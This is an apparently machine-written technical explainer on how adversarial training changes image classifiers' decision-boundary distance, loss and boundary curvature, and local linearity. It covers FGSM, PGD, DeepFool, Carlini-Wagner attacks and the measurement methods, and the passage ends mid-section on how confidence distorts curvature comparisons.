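# How adversarial training changes a neural network's boundary distance, curvature and local linearity

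## Adversarial training and the quantities it changes

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks, mostly image classifiers, harder to fool. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until the network labels a large set of images correctly. Adversarial training first alters each image slightly, in the way that most increases the network's error, and then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered image correctly. Researchers developed the method because, after ordinary training, almost any image that a network classifies correctly can be altered, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets it wrong. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example, and anyone with access to the weights can usually find one with little computation.

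Adversarially trained networks resist many adversarial changes to images, though far from all. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, each with one label, and adversarial training moves the borders of these regions farther from the images and makes them less curved. The network's error also becomes closer to a linear function of the image, and its derivatives with respect to the pixels begin to resemble the objects in the picture. A network trained only on unaltered images is called a standard model, and one trained adversarially is called a robust model.

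### Scores, loss and decision boundary

For a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a dataset that researchers use for much of this work, consists of colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so each image x is a point in a space of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions. The network computes one score zₖ(x) for each class k (these scores are also known as logits) and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

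p(k | x) = exp(zₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x))

Training also needs a single number that measures how wrong the network is, usually the cross-entropy loss, L(θ, x, y) = −log p(y | x), where θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. The loss is zero when the network assigns probability 1 to the correct class, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. In their review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) treat the search for an adversarial example as the geometric problem of finding a point close to the input x but on the other side of this boundary.

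### Norms and attacks

Closeness is commonly measured by the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation δ, the list of changes to the 3,072 values. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, √(Σ δᵢ²), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. The perturbation radius ε is the largest norm allowed. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the usual limits for CIFAR-10 are 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞, which allows every value to change by up to 8 steps on the original scale from 0 to 255. A perturbation can satisfy one limit and exceed the other. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit, while changing a single value by 0.5 satisfies the ℓ2 limit but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

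An attack is an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples within the radius. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a calculation about linear models to derive one that needs very little computation. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x. A perturbation δ changes it by w·δ. If each entry of δ may be at most ε in size, the most harmful choice is to move every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The score then changes by εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average magnitude of a weight. This change grows in proportion to n, while the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. With weights of equal magnitude, its typical effect grows only as √n, so it is about 55 times smaller for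 CIFAR-10 images.

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but one can approximate its loss near x by a linear function and attack that instead. The result is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. With ε = 0.25 in ℓ∞ and pixel values between 0 and 1, this single step made a standard network misclassify 89.4% of the test images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

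Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π moves the result back inside the allowed region. For ℓ∞, Π clips each value to within ε of the original. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the attack increases the loss. It normally starts from a random point inside the region. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, although the end points lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that there might be isolated perturbations with much higher loss that PGD does not find. Measured robust accuracy, the share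 of test images that a network still labels correctly under attack, therefore depends on the attack, and a stronger one may lower it.

### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem with another inside it:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The expectation E is over images x and labels y drawn from the data. The inner maximisation is an attack that finds, with the weights fixed, the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation is training, which chooses weights that make this worst loss small. If the worst loss were close to zero for every image, no attack, including any invented later, could fool the network with an allowed perturbation.

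With their settings for CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞, ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale), one training step goes as follows.

1. The algorithm draws a batch of images with their labels and shifts each colour value by a random amount between −8 and 8.
2. Holding the weights fixed, it computes the input gradient, moves every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result to the allowed range. It does this seven times.
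3. Holding the perturbed images fixed, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the original labels.
4. It updates the weights with that gradient and discards the perturbed images, since the changed network needs new ones.

The third step is meant to lower the worst-case loss, but it does not account for how the worst perturbation shifts when the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this omission when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds here, because common network components have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training.

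Seven attack steps add seven gradient computations to every weight update, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. Training on FGSM examples takes less. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014, averaging the loss on clean and perturbed digits, and the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that for large ε, a network can overfit to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and have no resistance to PGD, so it matters a great deal how well the training attack solves the inner problem.

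### One picture for the measured quantities

We can draw a flat slice through the 3,072-dimensional input space with a test image x at its center. The horizontal axis runs along the shortest perturbation, in ℓ2, that changes the predicted class, and the vertical axis runs along a random direction. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) shows similar slices for a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network.

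The decision boundary appears on the sheet as a curve that crosses the horizontal axis to the right of the dot. The distance from the dot to that crossing is the boundary distance, or input-space margin, which is the smallest ‖r‖ for which x + r gets a different label from x. The distance to the first crossing along any other line from the dot is a directional margin, which cannot be shorter than the boundary distance. It is usually much longer in random directions, which is why networks that fail on tiny adversarial perturbations tolerate a good deal of random noise. Boundary curvature is how sharply the boundary bends. The sheet shows bending in only one direction, but the full boundary is a 3,071-dimensional surface with a principal curvature for each of 3,071 perpendicular directions.

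The loss for the correct label is low at a correctly classified image and rises towards the decision boundary. With only two classes, the boundary is exactly the set of points where the loss equals log 2, about 0.69, because each class has probability one half there. The input gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest at the image and how steeply it rises. It has one entry for every colour value in the image, so it can be displayed as a picture. Loss curvature describes how the gradient changes as one moves away from the image. It is given by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, which has 3,072 eigenvalues for CIFAR-10.

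Finally, rest a flat board on the landscape so that it touches at the dot and has the same slope there. The local linearity error is the largest vertical gap between board and ground within the perturbation radius. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define it as

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x) |

with the weights and label left out of the notation. The Hessian describes the ground at the dot itself, while γ picks up the worst departure anywhere in the allowed region, including bumps some way off.

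Every derivative here is with respect to the input image, while the weights stay fixed. Much of the deep-learning literature uses the same words, "flat" and "sharp", for the loss as a function of the weights, which is a separate property.

The quantities can also vary independently. A straight boundary can run very close to the image, and a strongly curved one can stay far from it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that the distance to the boundary, whatever its shape, determines how easily an attack fools the network at a given point. In practice, adversarial training changes distance and shape together. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a standard ResNet-18 and trained it further on adversarial examples, the boundary in their slices moved away from the image and straightened. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports much bigger differences in distance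 between standard and robust networks than between the two architectures it compares, a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70-16.

### Too linear, or not linear enough?

The straightening was a surprise, because the best-known explanation of adversarial examples seemed to imply the reverse. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier speculation had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train, and the εmn calculation then applies to them almost as it does to a weighted sum. The evidence for this explanation was reasonable at the time. FGSM treats the loss as linear, and it worked. As the perturbation grew along the FGSM direction, the scores changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answers persisted over a broad range. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier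 both misread an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that resisting adversarial examples would probably require models that are more nonlinear, and better optimisers to train them.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training sharply reduced the curvature of the loss, which they presented as a direct reversal of the 2014 hypothesis. Their attack results also suggest that the loss became more linear. If it were linear throughout the allowed region, one FGSM step would find the worst ℓ∞ perturbation and further steps would not help. At an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, their standard ResNet-18 kept 38.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD, so the linear approximation greatly underestimated its vulnerability. After adversarial training, the two accuracies were much closer, at 61.0% and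 56.9%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind the hypothesis more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, and it is possible to compute where along a line the network changes from one linear piece to the next. The paper found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on different pieces, and that the network changes piece more often along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This is weaker evidence than the gap between FGSM and PGD, because counting pieces does not measure how much the slope changes between them, but it is hard to reconcile with a network that is simply linear around its inputs.

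Much of the conflict comes from the word "linear", which can blur the difference between slope and curvature. The 2014 calculation concerns slope, or how steeply a score responds when thousands of tiny changes add up, while the later measurements concern curvature, or how much that slope varies from point to point. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived a bound on the boundary distance that contains a separate term for each.

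### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust models usually do worse on unaltered images. The wide residual network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 95.2% with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 45.8% under 20-step PGD at ℓ∞ 8/255.

Newer robust models have narrowed the gap in clean accuracy. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean against robust accuracy through an adjustable penalty. The network reached 92.47% clean accuracy, and 67.42% at ℓ∞ 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The same architecture with standard training reaches 96.0%, according to Bunzel (2026) in *VanillaBench*, a comparison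 of 186 robust models with standard counterparts. The robust network's error rate on ordinary images is therefore nearly double, at 7.5% instead of 4.0%. This difference probably understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, since the robust network trained on many artificially generated images as well as on CIFAR-10.

Across the CIFAR-10 models at that radius, Bunzel puts the average loss of clean accuracy at 7.6 percentage points. The average is 8.5 points for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and uses a radius of 4/255, and 17.5 points for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images. About half of the 186 comparisons use a standard result from a closely related architecture because none had been published for the exact one. Excluding these comparisons lowers the CIFAR-100 average to 14.0 points and barely changes the other two. The loss is close to zero on MNIST, where a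 small loss is expected because the task is so easy. The four networks in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) all stay above 99.4% clean accuracy.

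## Measuring the distance to the decision boundary

A short formula gives the distance from an image to a linear classifier's decision boundary, but no practical method computes it exactly for a deep network of useful size. Researchers therefore search for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label and use its length as an estimate. To measure the effect of adversarial training, they take a standard and a robust model that differ only in training and pick test images that both classify correctly. They run the search on each image for both models, tighten the result with a binary search, and compare the two sets of distances, though each of these steps can distort the comparison.

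### The linear case

Suppose a classifier with two classes predicts by the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. The boundary is the flat surface where f is zero, and w is perpendicular to it. The shortest way across runs along w, where f changes by ‖w‖₂ for each unit of distance, so the ℓ2 distance is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

If f(x) = w·x + b, with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), then f(x) is 20 and ‖w‖₂ is 5, so x is 20/5 = 4 from the boundary. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is −(20/25)·(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which moves x to (0.6, 0.8), where f is zero.

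In ℓ∞ the divisor is ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, so the distance in the example is 20/7, or about 2.86. The calculation behind FGSM gives the score change, εmn, that a perturbation of size ε can produce. Since ‖w‖₁ equals mn, dividing the score by ‖w‖₁ gives the ε needed to reach the boundary. With more than two classes, the distance is the smallest result from applying the formula to the score difference between the predicted class and each other class.

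The distance is a ratio that does not change when w and b are both doubled. Doubling them doubles every score but leaves the boundary where it was, so a wide gap between scores does not show that the boundary is far away.

### Choosing the networks and the images

The adversarially trained network and the ordinary one it is compared with should share their architecture, training images and optimiser settings. Many published robust models have no ordinary counterpart that matches them in all three. For instance, if the boundary of Wu and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 lies farther from the inputs than that of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, its artificially generated training images may be part of the reason.

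Distance to the decision boundary is awkward to measure for images that a network already misclassifies. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that such an image needs no perturbation to cause an error, and that pushing it to the nearest boundary might even correct the mistake. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) assigns these images a distance of zero. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) measures the distance to the nearest boundary whether or not the image is classified correctly, so the two papers' averages measure different quantities.

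Using only images that both networks classify correctly avoids the problem, but it favours the robust model, which usually misclassifies more clean images. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, the standard ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 95.25% and the robust one has 90.83%, so the standard network is right and the robust one wrong on at least 4.4% of test images. If a misclassified image counts as distance zero, the standard network has the larger distance on all of these images, and the selection removes them.

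### Two minimum-norm attacks

*AttackBench* (2024) contrasts fixed-budget attacks such as PGD with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the closest adversarial example. Finding the closest example is harder because the attack must both find a misclassified point and shrink the perturbation, and the requirement that the label change is not differentiable.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, get round this by applying the linear formula repeatedly. Their attack, also called DeepFool, goes as follows.

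1. Starting at the image, it computes the score of every class and the gradient of each score with respect to the pixels.
2. It treats the scores as linear, estimates the distance to each rival class, and picks the nearest.
3. It moves to the estimated boundary with that class.
4. If the network still predicts the original label, it repeats the calculation from the new point.
5. Once the label has changed, it adds up the moves. It also lengthens the total by 2%, because the moves often end almost exactly on the boundary.

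DeepFool usually needs fewer than three rounds to reach the boundary, but it is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) gives one reason, which is that DeepFool's perturbation may not meet the boundary at a right angle, as the shortest one must. At any other angle, sliding the end point along the boundary could shorten the perturbation. DeepFool provably reaches the boundary under certain conditions, but the proof does not cover the angle.

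Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use a slower search. For a chosen target class t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x + δ) − zₜ(x + δ), 0 )

The first term penalises the length of the perturbation. The second stays positive until the target class has the highest score. If the constant c is too small, the perturbation stays close to zero. If c is too large, the search mostly follows the direction that lowers the second term fastest and ends up farther from the image than necessary. The attack therefore runs a binary search over c and keeps the shortest perturbation that works. To keep each pixel value between 0 and 1, it writes the value as ½(tanh(u) + 1) and optimises u. It also starts from several random points near the image, because gradient descent can settle in a poor local minimum. The estimate of the boundary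 distance is the length of the shortest successful perturbation over all the target classes.

On 1,000 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly, Carlini and Wagner's more intensive attack found perturbations with a mean ℓ2 length of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, at 0.17 and 0.85, but that comparison is less clean because they did not exclude images that the network already misclassified.

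A binary search between the image and the adversarial example locates the boundary crossing more precisely. The same step turns PGD into a rough distance measure. Ding and colleagues run PGD with a starting radius, keep the direction it finds, and search along that line for the point where the correct class and the highest-scoring other class have equal scores. This corrects the length of the perturbation but not its direction, so the result is only the margin in that direction.

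### Upper and lower bounds

An adversarial example at distance 0.3 proves that the boundary is at most 0.3 away, but a better attack might find a closer example. Estimates from attacks can therefore be too large but never too small. If the attack works less well on the robust model than on the standard one, part of the apparent gain in distance is an artefact.

A poor attack can give a misleading estimate of boundary distance. In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples and tracked its boundary distance with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM estimates overstated the benefit of the training and did not show a decrease in distance after the first pass through the data.

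A lower bound requires a certificate, a proof that no perturbation up to some length changes the label. The simplest kind extends the linear formula. If the correct class's score exceeds every other score by at least g, and this gap cannot shrink faster than K per unit of distance, then the boundary is at least g/K away. For a deep network, the K we can prove is often much larger than the true rate, which makes the bound too small to be useful.

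In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) narrowed the gap between the upper and lower bounds to less than 0.001 for a very small network, which had fewer than 100 hidden neurons and classified MNIST digits with 97% accuracy. They used a Carlini–Wagner attack to get an initial upper bound. They then searched between zero and that bound using Reluplex, a program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or produces one. They tested ten digits, with each of the nine wrong labels as a target, on a standard version of the network and a PGD-trained version.

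Reluplex finished on both the standard and the adversarially trained network for 35 of the 90 combinations of digit and target. Among these, adversarial training raised the mean minimum ℓ∞ distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Reluplex proves that these distances are minimal, so no future attack can change the result. The attack alone would have given nearly the same factor, since it overestimated the distance by about 12% on the standard network and 11% on the adversarially trained one. But in 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training reduced the minimum distance to the target class, by 12.8% on average.

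That is the strongest evidence that the increase in distance is real, though it comes from ten digits and a toy network. Exact verification is NP-complete, and in 2017 it could handle only a few hundred neurons. For large networks, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) recommends running a varied set of minimum-norm attacks and keeping the smallest distance found for each image. This is still an upper bound on the true distance, but it depends less on the weaknesses of a single attack.

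### Why an average is not enough

Plotting the share of images whose distance to the decision boundary exceeds ε, against ε, gives the robust accuracy at every radius. The area under this curve equals the mean distance, with misclassified images counted as zero, so two networks can have the same mean and very different curves.

Two networks' curves of robust accuracy against test radius can also cross. Ding and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks with PGD, one at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and the other at 16/255, and tested them with a combination of PGD attacks, including some built against other networks. The network trained at 8/255 had the higher robust accuracy at a test radius of 4/255 (67.7% against 58.0%), and the network trained at 16/255 had the higher at 16/255 (22.7% against 12.3%). At 8/255 they were almost equal (46.5% and 46.1%), so testing at that radius alone would have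 suggested that the training radius made no difference.

The ranking of models by robust accuracy often changes with the perturbation radius. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by their ℓ2 robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and 17 of them moved by at least five places when they varied the radius.

### Distances during training

After every epoch, or pass through the training data, Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to measure how far images were from the decision boundary. They used 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained one convolutional network normally and another with the same architecture after replacing half of the images in each batch with PGD examples.

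Before training, the boundary lay very close to the images. The average distance jumped during the first epoch in both the standard and robust networks. In the standard network it then fell, steeply at first, and was still falling late in the 40 epochs. In the robust network it stayed relatively high and declined only slightly. On MNIST, with a fully connected network, the average ℓ2 distance rose a little during adversarial training and ended nearly twice as high as with standard training.

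At least part of the difference on Fashion-MNIST, then, arises because adversarial training preserves distance that is lost in standard training. Overfitting does not explain this decrease well, because the distance fell while the test error was still improving, and it was about the same for training and test images. The architecture was also large enough to keep the boundary away, since it did so when trained with PGD examples.

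Mickisch and colleagues suggest a partial explanation. In both kinds of network, misclassified images lay closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Cross-entropy penalises misclassification, so training pulls the boundary towards these images. When the boundary passes one, the image becomes correctly classified but lies very close to the boundary, which lowers the average distance for the correctly classified group. However, that group's distances fell by more than this effect can account for, and Mickisch and colleagues do not explain the rest.

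These curves use only DeepFool's distance estimates. If DeepFool's overestimate changed as the networks trained, some of the change in the curves would come from the attack. The large difference between the two kinds of training is probably real, because it agrees with the exact MNIST distances, but the small trends late in training are less certain.

### Fifty directions around each image

The boundary distance describes only the nearest point on the boundary. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* measures the distance in many more directions, using 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. It uses two ResNet-50s, one with standard training and one trained on perturbations of ℓ2 radius 0.5. For each image, the method first searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. It then searches for the shortest label-changing perturbation perpendicular to the first,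 then for one perpendicular to both, and so on until it has 50 perturbations.

The first direction gives the ordinary boundary distance. The paper reports accuracy at several lengths, each equal to the network's clean accuracy multiplied by the share of the 100 images that keep their label at that length.

| ℓ2 length | Standard: accuracy | Standard: images keeping their label | Robust: accuracy | Robust: images keeping their label |
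|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 100 | 90.83% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 54 | 86.29% | 95 |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 2 | 79.93% | 88 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0 | 65.4% | 72 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 36.33% | 40 |
| 2 | 0% | 0 | 2.72% | 3 |

The median distance is between 0.1 and 0.25 for the standard network and between 0.5 and 1 for the robust one, so it at least doubled and may have grown up to tenfold. However, 28 of the 100 images are within 0.5 of the robust network's boundary, even though the network was trained at that radius. Both the body of the paper and its table report that distances increase, though the abstract could suggest the opposite because it refers to how much distances and curvatures "reduce near dataset samples after adversarial training".

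The distance to the boundary grows slowly in later directions. Along the tenth direction, a perturbation of length 0.25 changes the standard network's prediction on 89 of the 100 images, and one of length 2 changes the robust network's prediction on 81. With ten classes, a linear classifier has at most nine flat boundaries between an image's class and the other classes, so the search would find at most nine perpendicular directions that reach a boundary. It found 50 for every image, so the boundary must bend even in the robust network, where the paper finds it flatter.

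The method also draws 100 random directions from the space spanned by the perturbations and uses a binary search to find the boundary along each. As the number of dimensions grows, the distances increase smoothly but less than proportionally, mostly over the first few dimensions. The boundary is only occasionally much farther away between the 50 perturbation directions than along them, and less often in the robust network. One would expect this to be common if adversarial examples were isolated pockets, or if the boundary reached towards the image in a few sharp spikes. The average distances are probably somewhat too low, because the paper leaves out crossings outside the valid range of pixel values, which tend to be more distant. It kept at least 40% of the sampled directions for the standard network and 60% for the robust one.

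Adversarial training also changes which classes lie nearby. For each of the ten original classes, the paper computes the entropy of the labels found across the 50 directions, −Σ qₖ log qₖ, where qₖ is the share of directions that lead to class k. The entropy is low when one or two classes dominate and high when many appear about equally often. Adversarial training raised it for eight of the ten classes, for example from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer and from 1.56 to 1.97 for cats, and lowered it for birds and ships.

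The paper interprets the wider mix of nearby classes as a weaker link between distance and meaning, since the classes nearest an image are no longer mainly the ones that resemble it. Another possibility is that adversarial training increases the distance to the closest classes most, which leaves the other classes at similar distances. The entropy figures don't distinguish between these explanations, and they are based on ten images per class. The increase in entropy is also smaller in the other architecture the paper tests.

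### When adversarial training must enlarge the margin

Adversarial training lowers the highest loss within a fixed radius of each input, which only indirectly affects the distance to the boundary. Ding and colleagues worked out when it also moves the boundary farther away. Their loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, so it is negative for a correctly classified input and zero on the boundary. Let d be the margin of one image, meaning its distance to the boundary, and suppose a training update lowers the highest value of this loss within radius ε of that image.

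The margin provably grows in the case where ε equals d. Before the update, the worst value is zero, reached where the boundary touches the edge of the allowed region. After the update, this value is negative, so the network classifies the whole region correctly and the boundary has moved outward.

If ε is smaller than d, the worst loss value is already negative and becomes more negative. The boundary must stay beyond ε, but it may still move inward from d. However, the surface where the loss equals its old worst value provably moves outward. That surface lies between the image and the boundary, so the paper describes this case as maximising a lower bound on the margin.

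If the training radius ε is larger than the distance d to the decision boundary, lowering the worst loss within ε does not guarantee a larger margin. Suppose the boundary is 2 away and the radius is 8. An update might cut the worst loss, at distance 8, from 6 to 4 but raise the loss at distance 1.5 from −1 to 0, which is its value at the boundary. The margin would then shrink from 2 to 1.5 even though the worst loss had fallen. When ε exceeds d, training maximises only an upper bound on the margin.

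These results concern one image and assume that the attack finds the worst case. Real training updates the weights for many images at once, and with cross-entropy the argument holds only approximately. Still, it predicts that a large radius will cause problems early in training, when most margins are small. When Ding and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 24/255 from the start, it reached only 10.9% clean accuracy, which is near chance. When they raised the radius gradually from zero over 50 epochs, the network reached 58.4% clean accuracy and 41.1% robust accuracy at 8/255 under their combined PGD attacks.

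Earlier experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues supported the same conclusion. Five epochs of further training on DeepFool examples increased the boundary distance by about 50% for their MNIST networks and 40% for one CIFAR-10 network. Doubling or tripling the length of the perturbations made the networks less robust. They attributed this to large perturbations that can turn a 1 into a real 7, so that the network learns from a wrong label. That may well happen with digits, but it cannot fully explain the result for the CIFAR-10 network at 24/255, because the gradual schedule ended at the same radius and worked.

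Training with a large radius can also increase the average margin while some images' margins stay close to zero. Ding and colleagues tracked the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images during PGD training at an ℓ2 radius of 2.5, five times the usual limit. The average margin increased and some margins exceeded 2.5, but 37.8% were still below 0.05 at the end. That 37.8% includes misclassified images, which have a margin of zero by definition, so a comparison limited to correctly classified images would exclude much of this group.

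Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training instead estimates the margin of each correctly classified image and uses it as that image's perturbation radius, so ε stays close to the true margin d. It leaves misclassified images unperturbed and stops trying to enlarge a margin once it exceeds a set cap. In the ℓ2 experiment, it reduced the share of margins below 0.05 to 20.4%. An MMA network with an ℓ∞ cap of 32/255 and a network trained with PGD at 8/255 had similar clean accuracy (84.4% and 85.1%) and similar robust accuracy at 8/255 under the combined PGD attacks (47.2% and 46.5%). At 16/255, the MMA network's robust accuracy was higher, at 18.9% against 12.3%.

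## Measuring the curvature of the loss and of the boundary

Researchers measure loss curvature at the image and boundary curvature at a point on the decision boundary, usually the one nearest the image. A network can have either kind without the other. If its scores are linear, the boundary between any two classes is flat, but the cross-entropy loss still curves because the softmax and the logarithm are not linear. If a network assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, its loss at that image is close to zero and nearly flat, whatever the shape of the boundary.

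### Eigenvalues of the loss Hessian

For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian H of the loss has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, about 9.4 million. Its eigenvalues have a direct meaning. If u is a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, moving a short distance s along u changes the input gradient by λs in the direction of u. Researchers rarely compute the entries one at a time. They work with the product of H and a direction v of length 1, which takes only two gradient computations to approximate:

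Hv ≈ (∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)) / h

The step h is the distance from the image to the point where the second gradient is computed. Repeating the Hv calculation for each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel directions is a feasible way to get the whole matrix, but the Hessian for a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has more than 22 billion entries. Power iteration avoids building the matrix. It starts from a random v, computes Hv, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats with that as the new v. The vector normally turns towards the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. Library eigensolvers refine this method to return many eigenvalues, and they need only a function that computes Hv. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) used MATLAB's solver in this way on Hessians too large to store.

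### The choice of step

Letting h shrink to zero, as in calculus, would remove much of what researchers want to measure in most image classifiers. The usual activation function, ReLU, outputs max(0, a) for an input a, so the scores are linear on each of a huge number of small pieces, with kinks where the pieces meet. Inside each piece, the second derivatives of the scores are exactly zero.

The loss still has some curvature there, which comes from the softmax and the logarithm. If J is the matrix of score gradients and p the vector of class probabilities, the Hessian inside a piece is

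H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

With ten classes, this matrix has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, all positive. If the measured curvature of a ReLU network has a negative eigenvalue, or more than nine nonzero eigenvalues, the cause must be kinks within the step h or numerical error.

A finite step picks up these kinks, but the estimated curvature then depends on the step length h. Suppose the slope of a function jumps from 0 to 1 at a distance of 0.01 from the image. With any h below 0.01, the estimated curvature is zero. With h = 0.02 it is 50, and with h = 0.5 it is 2. A real network has many small kinks, which partly average out, but curvatures measured with different step lengths are still not directly comparable. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose a finite step because an attack moves a finite distance and is little affected by very local variations in the gradient. They do not give the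 value of h in their account of the measurements.

### Curvature before and after adversarial fine-tuning

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues started with ResNet-18 networks that had standard training on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They fine-tuned these networks on DeepFool examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. They chose fine-tuning over adversarial training from scratch to isolate the effect of the adversarial examples from other differences between training runs. It isolates that effect imperfectly, because they compared the fine-tuned networks with the originals and not with networks trained for the same number of extra epochs on clean images.

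They computed all 3,072 eigenvalues for each of 100 random test images, sorted each image's eigenvalues and averaged the sorted lists to get what they call a curvature profile. In the original networks, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were small. Fine-tuning sharply reduced the large ones on both datasets.

They also measured whether the loss curves most in the direction in which it rises fastest. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they computed |u · ∇L| / ‖∇L‖, where u is the unit eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The value is 1 when u and the gradient are parallel, 0 when they are perpendicular, and typically about 0.02 for two random directions in 3,072 dimensions. The average rose from 0.43 (an angle of about 65 degrees) before fine-tuning to 0.90 (about 26 degrees) after it.

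Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use this alignment to argue that their bound relating curvature to boundary distance is fairly tight. The alignment may also indicate where the remaining curvature comes from. In a network with two classes and linear scores, the matrix H above has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is parallel to the gradient. An alignment of 0.90 might therefore mean that fine-tuning removed most of the bending in the scores and left mainly the curvature of the softmax and the logarithm. This is only suggestive, because with ten classes the eigenvector and the gradient need not be exactly parallel even when the scores are linear.

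### How confidence distorts the comparison

Loss curvature can change a great deal when the boundary does not move at all. Take a classifier with one input, x, and a score wx, which predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. For an image of the positive class at x = 1, the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) is

L(x) = log(1 + exp(−wx))

The boundary is at x = 0 for every positive w, so the image is always at distance 1 from it. Raising w only makes the classifier more confident. With σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)), the loss has a slope of size wσ(−wx) and a second derivative of w²σ(wx)σ(−wx).

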